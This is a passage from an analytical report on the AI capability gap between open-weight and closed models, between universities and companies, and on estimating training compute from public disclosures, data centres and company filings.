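The rest comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. Epoch counts the open model as having caught up if it beats an older closed model in at least 5% of those samples. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six, close to the lag implied by the points.

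This rule has a larger effect when scores rise in jumps. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2, slightly below GPT-5's 150.0. Under the strict rule, it had matched only closed models released before GPT-5, so its lag is counted from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and comes to 5.7 months. If the two models count as tied, the lag is counted from when a better closed model replaced GPT-5. Assuming that was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November, the lag is 2.3 months. The 1.8-point difference, worth about six weeks at the trend pace, changes the lag by more than three months.

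The tie rule also tends to produce a shorter lag when the data are poorer, because less certain scores make it easier for an open model to win 5% of the samples. Six months is therefore the better figure to compare with the 8-point gap, and four months is better read as the shortest lag that the data do not rule out.

### Why the tests disagree

The measured gap depends most on the choice of test. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their set of coding, research and office tasks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 less than eleven weeks before they published, so the lag on those tasks had almost vanished, though they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. But when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on building software exploits, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin,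 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

Two broad indexes can also give different estimates of the lag. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots the lag of each leading open model on the ECI. Its curve differs from one based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular composite of about ten tests, where the lag seems to shrink sharply for the latest models.

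Tuning to public tests probably explains much of the difference between public and private benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that it may make its estimate too low. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US companies do because they want to appear close behind. He notes that open models are far behind on a few unusual tests but unexpectedly strong on many others, and rejects the idea that tuning alone explains their position.

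Private tests also have biases, some of which exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting services, and a badly configured service can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Developers of closed models have also had some access to supposedly private questions, as OpenAI had with FrontierMath, which could raise the closed models' scores. These biases, as well as cheating on public tests, can contribute to the difference between the 8-to-10-month figure and the public one.

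Missing scores can also change the measured gap. In October 2025 Epoch AI thought its estimate of the current gap was probably too large, because it lacked enough results to score new open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its May 2026 data had no ECI score for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the model came out in April and AISI considered it a candidate for the best open model at hacking.

Testers also decide how much computing each model may use. AISI gave every model the same allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At list prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If AISI had instead given every model the same budget in dollars, the open models could have made more or longer attempts, which might have shortened the lag. AISI also did no special work to get the best performance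 from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

The date of the comparison matters because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. AISI, Barry and the threshold method all measure back from an open model's release, when the lag is smallest. Epoch's 2026 average is shorter than the others, mainly because of the tie rule, even though it also includes the time between releases, which should make it longer.

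These differences make it hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI says it is, at least for hacking, since its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 gave lags of 6 to 10 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data showing that the gap narrowed to between four and eight months over two years. On the 17 benchmarks, however, the gap widened from January 2025 onward. AISI's comparison is more consistent because one institution tested all the models, but it covers only hacking. The results for GLM-5.2 also came before any open model had to match the large jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

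### Cycles of catching up

Cloutier and colleagues argue against viewing the gap as a single trend line. In their account, a leading company discovers a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose different benchmarks for each.

In the early era, developers mostly made models larger. Meta's Llama-2-70B started with a composite score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models took well over a year to catch up, until July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, which open models matched in 8.5 months. The current era focuses on agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Cloutier and colleagues date its start to Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 overtook after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves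 with each era.

Three data points are few for a trend, and the last one depends on the choice of starting model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. With that figure, the delay fell by less than a third between the last two eras. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because they found it more reliable in use. That is a reasonable criterion, but it differs from the benchmark scores used to decide when open models have caught up.

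The idea of cycles doesn't depend on the halving. It fits the wide swings in Epoch's data, and it means that a lag measured just after a leading company's breakthrough will differ from one measured a few months later, even if open developers keep learning at the same speed.

### How much distillation contributes

Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) is the most disputed explanation for how open developers keep up. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as one of several ways a leading company's methods spread, including reverse engineering. If it is the main way, closed companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking customers who collect outputs in bulk.

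Lambert thinks the focus on distillation misses how developers now train models. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning in "environments", software in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. Leading US companies pay very large sums for new environments and datasets, and the companies that follow them, often in China, buy the same products later at a steep discount. On this view, blocking distillation would affect the lag less than the focus on it suggests, because part of the lag comes from waiting for prices to fall.

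Lambert's account also implies the lag will vary by subject. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, so outsiders can build coding environments fairly easily. Material for accounting, law or healthcare is more often private, and he expects open models to struggle more there. He admits that evidence on these newer fields is very limited.

The headline of The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at exploits. A distilled model learns from another model's outputs, and closed models with safeguards refuse many requests for exploits. A model trained heavily on their outputs might therefore do well at ordinary coding but badly at attacks. However, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, which complicates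 this explanation. Either Zhipu trained that skill by other means, or the model's general coding ability carried over to exploits.

These arguments don't establish how many months distillation takes off the gap. Measuring that would require training similar models with and without a stronger model's outputs and comparing their scores. Until someone does this, the claim that distillation narrows the gap is much better supported than any estimate of the size of its effect.

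### From open models to unreleased ones

The open-weight lag tends to understate how far open models trail the best existing AI, because leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI makes this point about its own estimate. A shorter lag may also mean only that companies delayed releasing their closed models.

Claude Mythos Preview is a rare case in which outsiders can measure the lag from a date before a model's general release. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, so that they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models of similar capability, including GLM-5.3, had arrived "five months" after the announcement. The delay was shorter, because GLM-5.3 was already available when Cloutier and colleagues wrote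 about it on 21 August.

That comparison is loose, though. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and two models can both build exploits without being equally good at it. Barry's lag of six to seven months, if counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The case therefore supports a delay of under five months for being able to build exploits, but not for matching the restricted model's full ability.

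A fuller estimate would start from the end of training. Cloutier and colleagues state that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. If an open model matched Fable 5 four months after that release, it would do so nearly eight months after Anthropic first had the capability. If the delay between training and release were as long as GPT-4's, the total would exceed eleven months.

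These sums combine a measured lag with an internal delay that the open-weight data cannot supply, so somebody has to disclose or guess it. They also leave out the time open developers hold their finished models. When AISI published its results in July, it was still waiting to test Kimi K3 because Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

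## Universities and public laboratories compared with companies

Researchers usually count models, people, chips and papers to measure how far universities trail companies in building frontier models, and these counts do not all lead to the same conclusion.

### Who makes the notable models

Counts of AI models by type of maker usually come from a database that Epoch AI maintains. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute HAI, uses it to sort the 95 notable models of 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own (91.6%), universities built one, companies and universities together built five, and other organisations built two.

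Epoch's staff pick the models by hand, using criteria such as advances in the state of the art, historical importance and citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Its figures reflect the database on 12 February 2026, and Epoch keeps adding models, including old ones. The count of one also leaves out universities' joint work. A separate tally that credits each institution involved in a model gives Tsinghua University in Beijing four notable models for 2025.

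Companies overtook universities in building the most compute-intensive AI models during the 2010s. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, started from about 650 notable models and dropped those that qualified only through wide use, a test companies meet easily because they already have customers. Among models in the top quarter of their period for training compute, university laboratories built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Company teams working alone built around 81% in 2022.

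Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reached a similar result in a 2023 *Science* article, which MIT IDE introduces in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. They found that companies' share of the ten largest models by number of parameters rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. The benchmark results are closer to a measure of capability than the count of large models, but they do not show the size of the lead.

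Companies' share of notable models is already above 90%, so it would barely rise even if they pulled much further ahead of universities next year. The count also misses any model unknown outside its developer, although the database has a category for unreleased models that have become known.

### Where AI researchers work

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched published papers to US Census employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Pay is one likely reason. In 2021, the top 1% of earners made at least about $1.94 million in industry, compared with $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar shift among 150,000 computer scientists toward top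 technology firms between 2005 and 2020.

Employment records capture researchers who move to industry more reliably than counts based on papers, because researchers who make a permanent move from a university publish 65% fewer papers a year on average afterward. This drop in publishing also complicates a finding in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which used publication data to show that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after such a move. If companies keep their most valuable results private, the published work would look weaker even if the researchers' work were as good as before.

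In their employment data, Akcigit and colleagues class everyone outside universities and similar colleges as industry, including people at nonprofit laboratories. The data omit engineers who have never published a paper. The growth in moves from universities to industry came mainly from young researchers joining firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

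Newer figures suggest that the share of new AI PhDs entering industry has begun to fall. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that this share rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020 in North America. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a commentary on Stanford HAI's data, gives a peak of 77% in 2022 and 62.75% in 2024. Over those two years the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22%. For every 100 graduates in 2022, 77 entered industry, and about 77 of the corresponding 122 graduates did so in 2024. On these figures, the number entering industry stayed flat while the share fell, although Stanford HAI describes the share as flat.

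Universities took the additional graduates. That helps them teach and do research that needs few chips, but it does not give them the means to train a frontier model.

### Chips and public computing

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with company authors used machines about five times as powerful as those of other teams, and around 30% of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped university group. The comparison covers only published work, so it leaves out the large training runs that companies never describe and probably understates the gap at the frontier.

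A comparison of single training runs gives a much larger ratio. Among models that learn from unlabelled data, ProtT5-XXL was the largest that Besiroglu and colleagues could find from a university-led team. The team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government site, and the largest company model used more than 100 times as much compute. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimate that training compute doubles every six months. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so at that pace the public run was at least 3.3 years behind in scale. The models also had different purposes, since ProtT5-XXL learned from protein sequences while companies were spending their largest budgets on general-purpose language models.

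Comparing chip counts would understate the gap in compute between universities and companies, because university teams have to share public machines. Suppose a public supercomputer has a tenth as many chips as a company's cluster, all equally fast. A university team gets a tenth of the machine for ten days, while the company uses its whole cluster for 100 days, a realistic length for a leading run according to Stanford HAI's data. The company's run uses 1,000 times as much compute as the university's, although its cluster is only ten times larger. A government could cut that ratio to 100 by giving one team the entire machine for the ten days, but every other project would have to wait.

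Demand for public computing already exceeds supply. On Canada's national research platform, requests for graphics processors, the chips most used in AI, had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only about 20% of them, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. They also report that in 2021 US agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI and the European Commission planned to spend about $1.2 billion, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The company total is roughly 125 times the public one, though it covers all corporate spending on AI, while the public total includes only two funders.

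Programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the UK's AI Research Resource aim to give academics more computing time. Besiroglu and colleagues would reserve such resources for work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety research, explanations of how large models work, and models for neglected tropical diseases. A university can do much of this work without matching a company's largest training run. Besiroglu and colleagues also suspect that the divide is smaller in China, where state-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have had generous funding and computing for large models.

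### Fewer papers from companies

Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released open-source training code for only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 and withheld it for 80. In 2020, the number of models with open-source training code was about equal to the number whose code was withheld.

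Counts of missing code are fairly reliable because researchers know that each model exists and can check what its developer published. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. All-university teams released their code for about 81% of papers, compared with about 49% for all-company teams, as estimated from a statistical fit. The sample is small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

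Nobody has a comparable list of the findings that companies chose not to write up. Researchers count published papers, and their results depend heavily on how they define a company paper.

| Papers counted | What counts as a company paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI conferences (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson) | At least one company author | 22% in 2000, 38% in 2020 |
| AI papers in a large bibliographic database (Akcigit and colleagues) | Author employed in industry | 27% around 2000, 32% by about 2019 |
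| AI papers in English, worldwide (Stanford HAI) | Author's institution is a company | 11.5% in 2024 |
| The year's 100 most-cited AI papers (Stanford HAI) | Company authors only | 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022, 6 in 2024 |

Companies' presence in AI research grew for most of the 2010s. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) found that their share of deep-learning papers at ten conferences rose more sharply after 2012, mainly because of the largest technology firms. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined experimental papers at five conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then dropped notably.

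Some of the decline may reflect changes in where companies publish and with whom. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found a fall in industry-funded conference papers after 2020, but suggested that companies were moving to cheaper and faster outlets, such as sites that post papers without peer review. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that joint papers had grown in number and share since 2017 and 2018. This growth affects the count of most-cited papers, which lists joint work separately. Google took part in seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, while companies publishing without outside partners produced six in total.

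A company's share of AI publications can also fall while its output stays the same. The total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, so if a company had published 1,000 papers in both years, its share would have dropped from about 1% to 0.4%.

Even a real fall in the number of papers a company publishes could mean either that it is making fewer findings or that it is keeping more of them secret. For example, a company that used to publish eight of its ten findings a year and now publishes two may still be making ten, or it may be making only three. Secrecy could widen the gap by depriving universities of results to build on, but no one can tell from the number of papers whether that has happened.

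Paper counts can differ widely from research activity. In Akcigit and colleagues' figures, industry's share of researchers rose from 48% around 2000 to 68% by 2019, while its share of papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Paper counts alone would therefore have missed most of the movement of researchers to companies. If universities accounted for the rest of the researchers and papers, the average university researcher produced about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher around 2000, and about 4.5 times as many by 2019.

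The papers that companies still publish may be unrepresentative too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that company papers have documented their methods better than university papers since 2018. One explanation it offers is that the remaining company papers are essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, readers can learn little from them about the work that goes into a company's next model.

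### What a small budget can still do

Universities wrote 68.1% of AI papers in 2024 and have produced more of the most-cited papers than companies every year since 2021. Their share has fallen mainly in subjects that need heavy computing. Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 1.2 million papers in 25 branches of machine learning and found that a 10% increase in abstract words associated with heavy computing went with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written by university-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8%.

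Careful work on data can also partly make up for having less hardware. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but performs about as well on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits this to how the developers selected, cleaned and deduplicated the training data. Matching one company's model on several tests is well short of matching the frontier, but it shows that the relative size of two models does not measure their relative ability.

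These cases support the objection that model counts measure spending rather than knowledge. A university group could understand a training method as well as a company does but never appear in Epoch's database because it could not pay for the training run. Besiroglu and colleagues add that academics may find small improvements to a well-explored kind of model less scientifically interesting, even though those improvements are valuable to a company selling such a model.

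The objection is weaker for research on the largest models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson point out that AI has no clean division between basic research at universities and applied work at companies. The transformer, for example, was a scientific advance that companies put into products almost immediately. Some abilities also appear only in very large models, so a researcher with a small one cannot study them.

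Open-weight models let universities avoid part of this problem. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and about 3% of all NeurIPS papers in 2021 studied or experimented with it or related models. A university that downloads a leading open model today can examine abilities that closed models reached roughly three to ten months earlier. It still cannot repeat the training run or test how different training data would have changed the result. The shortage of compute limits those experiments far more than the age of the model does.

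## Training compute, disclosed and estimated

Training a large model, even in secret, requires many chips, so a company's compute limits how large its models can be. Buying, housing and powering those chips leaves traces in public records, which outsiders can use to estimate how large an unreleased model could be. These estimates are relevant to the gap between released and unreleased models, but they measure the resources used to train a model, not its capabilities.

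### Two ways to count the operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, describes two main methods. An outsider who knows a model's size and how much data it learned from can count the operations directly. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations again. The total is six per parameter per token:

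training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 300 billion parameters (3 × 10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) therefore takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

An error in either input causes a proportional error in the result. The parameter count is especially hard to get right because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only those active parameters. A contributor to *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, guessed that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters in total, based on the memory of the chips Anthropic might use. If one in eight is active, the active count is 1.25 trillion. If one in 30 is active, roughly the ratio in the open model Kimi K2, the count is about 330 billion and the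 compute estimate is almost three-quarters lower.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × seconds

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the run achieves 40% of that. The run uses 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The table shows how the total changes when only one input changes.

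| Input | Value in the example | Plausible alternative | New estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 150,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Peak speed | 10¹⁵ per second | 1.5 × 10¹⁵, with less precise arithmetic | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Share used | 40% | 30% to 50% | 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Duration | 90 days | 9 months | 9.3 × 10²⁶ |

Chips never reach their peak speed for long, because they wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's guide gives 30% to 50% of peak speed as typical for large runs, but a separate Epoch AI analysis had estimates of this share for only 22 models. The share also varies with the kind of training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on a slightly inferior chip and much less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends most of its time producing answers.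 Their range for reinforcement learning is 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, so this figure is very uncertain. At 10%, the example run would come to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Duration is uncertain because training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that their length grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year from 2020, and expects runs longer than about nine months to make little economic sense.

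When outsiders know neither a model's design nor its hardware, they can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve between compute and score, using models whose compute is known. It uses each curve to find the compute that matches the other model's score, then takes the median across all the benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

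Estimating training compute from benchmark scores doesn't help measure the capability gap, because nobody outside the company that built an unreleased model has its scores. Anyone who had them could judge the model without a compute estimate. The method also fails for reasoning models, which raise their scores by using more compute when they answer.

### What companies still disclose

OpenAI used to publish enough for others to estimate training compute with a simple calculation. In 2020 it wrote that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models for generating pictures, had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, or days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI's guide uses this figure in a worked example. Epoch AI had to assume only the precision of the arithmetic and that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed to reach an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

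By mid-2025 the largest developers gave outsiders much less information. Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act. It rated nine of its estimates as high-precision. Those nine models came from Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Inflection and three Chinese companies, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Only Inflection had reported its total directly, for Inflection-2. Epoch gave no figure for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judged only that they had probably crossed the threshold.

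Sometimes the best evidence of a model's training compute is a remark about its cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

Epoch AI's database gives each entry a 90% confidence range. The range extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training duration. The central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the range runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The top of that range is higher than the estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released two years later.

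The only training compute figures for closed frontier models of 2026 seem to be informal guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5" and possibly GPT-5.5 as well. That would be nearly three times Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the figure, and it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate because the post identifies the model only tentatively.

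### Power, chips and money

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes tracking their construction through satellite images, public permits and other open sources. *Largest AI Data Center* explains how to convert a site's power capacity into computing capacity, using the energy efficiency of the chips its operator most likely bought. A few operators disclose their chips, as SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did for its Colossus sites.

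In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre by power, at about 946 megawatts. By 6 November New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site at Abilene had 824 megawatts. A report from the same day, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, still ranked Colossus 2 as the world's largest, but by computing capacity. A site with more efficient chips can do more work with less electricity.

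A server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 946 megawatts could power roughly 740,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, those chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 could perform more, because its newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Chip sales give an industry-wide total for computing power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a database of chip sales drawn from financial reports and company disclosures. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, but Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Much of the compute that goes elsewhere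 serves cloud customers and other uses, such as ranking posts and advertisements, so a jump in sales or spending doesn't mean that any particular company is training a larger model.

Company filings provide figures from the developers themselves. Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, more than in the whole first half.

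Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most $2.38 billion, or 27%, of Anthropic's compute spending, and free use of Claude at most $640 million. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models. The prospectus does not divide that sum further, give figures in gigawatts or break compute down by type of chip. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

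Denain and Wu's method can convert the $5.93 billion into FLOP. They assume that an hour on one chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00 and that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of the chip's peak speed. The money would then buy between 1.1 × 10²⁷ and 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP if all of it went into pretraining. Anthropic rents four families of chips on long contracts, so the hourly prices it pays could fall outside the assumed range.

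A company's compute purchases also appear in its suppliers' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, pointed out that SpaceX's prospectus recorded a deal to provide Anthropic with capacity for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's prospectus, a few months later, implied payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the agreed capacity. Google and Amazon have larger arrangements with Anthropic, but their filings include these only in company-wide totals.

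### One building, many uses

How the chips are being used is the hardest thing for outsiders to learn. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that cloud customers can use a supercomputer from anywhere, so its location doesn't show what it is being used for. The same data centre can run experiments, train a model and answer customers' questions, sometimes on the same day.

Satellite images of Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, would be identical whether Anthropic used the site for training or only for serving. According to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), the deal covers more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips for both purposes. Tom's Hardware, relying on a broker's report, wrote that Anthropic uses the site only for serving because its mix of chip types makes it inefficient for training. At the rates in the earlier example,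 a 90-day training run on all 220,000 chips would perform 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok-3 needed. If the broker is right, Anthropic does no training there.

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total power use over time. It used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. It also reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

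Even the research half goes mostly to work other than training released models. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
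| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on running experiments, generating synthetic training data, testing ideas at small scale and training models that the companies never released. Spending on unreleased models matters most for measuring the private lead, but it is grouped with spending on failed experiments. The shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's falls to 12.2% without its video models, one of which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train.

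If Anthropic's share lay between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, the $5.93 billion would have paid for between 1 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP of final training runs, probably spread over several models. That range is wide enough to include both a model trained with less compute than Grok-3 and one trained with more than twice as much.

The division can also shift while the total keeps growing. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic counts internal use of Claude as research spending, so a similar rise there would look to outsiders like a larger training budget. A fall in training may be just as hard to see. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*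 (2026). The company had booked most of its capacity long in advance, so the delay would hardly have changed its compute bill.

### From compute to capability

An outsider who knew exactly how much compute an unreleased model had used would still be unsure how capable it was, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of compute.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was far more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that earlier versions of GPT had each been about 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

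GPT-4.5 also illustrates how compute estimates based on test scores can be too low when a model performs worse than expected for its compute. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that seems to come from its benchmark results, but elsewhere on the same page groups it with Grok-3, which used seven times that amount.

Researchers describe improvement in methods as an efficiency gain. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a developer can match last year's capability with a third of the compute. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 to 60 times. The difference between these estimates compounds each year, as the table shows for two training runs of equal size.

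| Time between the runs | Advantage of the later run at 3 times a year | Advantage at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 7.7 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 60 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 3,600 times |

These multiples can be converted to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index if we make the strong assumption that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of "effective compute" (operations multiplied by efficiency). The public frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. Each year, the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4 to 5, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and methods also become more efficient. If training runs grow by a factor of 4.5, a year of progress multiplies effective compute by 13.5 if efficiency rises by a factor of 3, or by 270 if it rises by a factor of 60.

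A company that repeats last year's largest run with this year's methods gains only from better efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency makes up 42% of the total gain under the lower estimate (a factor of 3 out of a combined 13.5) and 73% under the higher one (60 out of 270). The new model would therefore score about 6 or 10 points higher, respectively. Even an outsider who knows the exact compute is left with this 4-point uncertainty, equal to more than three months of frontier progress.

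The compute is uncertain too. A "likely" entry in Epoch AI's database can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. On the same assumptions, a tenfold error corresponds to 6 points if methods improve 60-fold a year and 12 points if they improve threefold. Twelve points is about the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released ten months later.

Secret methods add an error that outsiders cannot measure. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that activating one in 30 of a model's parameters, instead of one in eight, doubles effective compute. By the calculations above, that doubling is worth 2 to 4 points, and a company could make the change without buying any chips. The same post warns that a shortage of training data might cancel part of the benefit in later models. Reasoning models further weaken the link between training compute and capability because they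 use additional compute after training, when they answer. METR, with access to internal data, found that growth in compute had not caused Anthropic's recent speed-up.

### Who could have trained it

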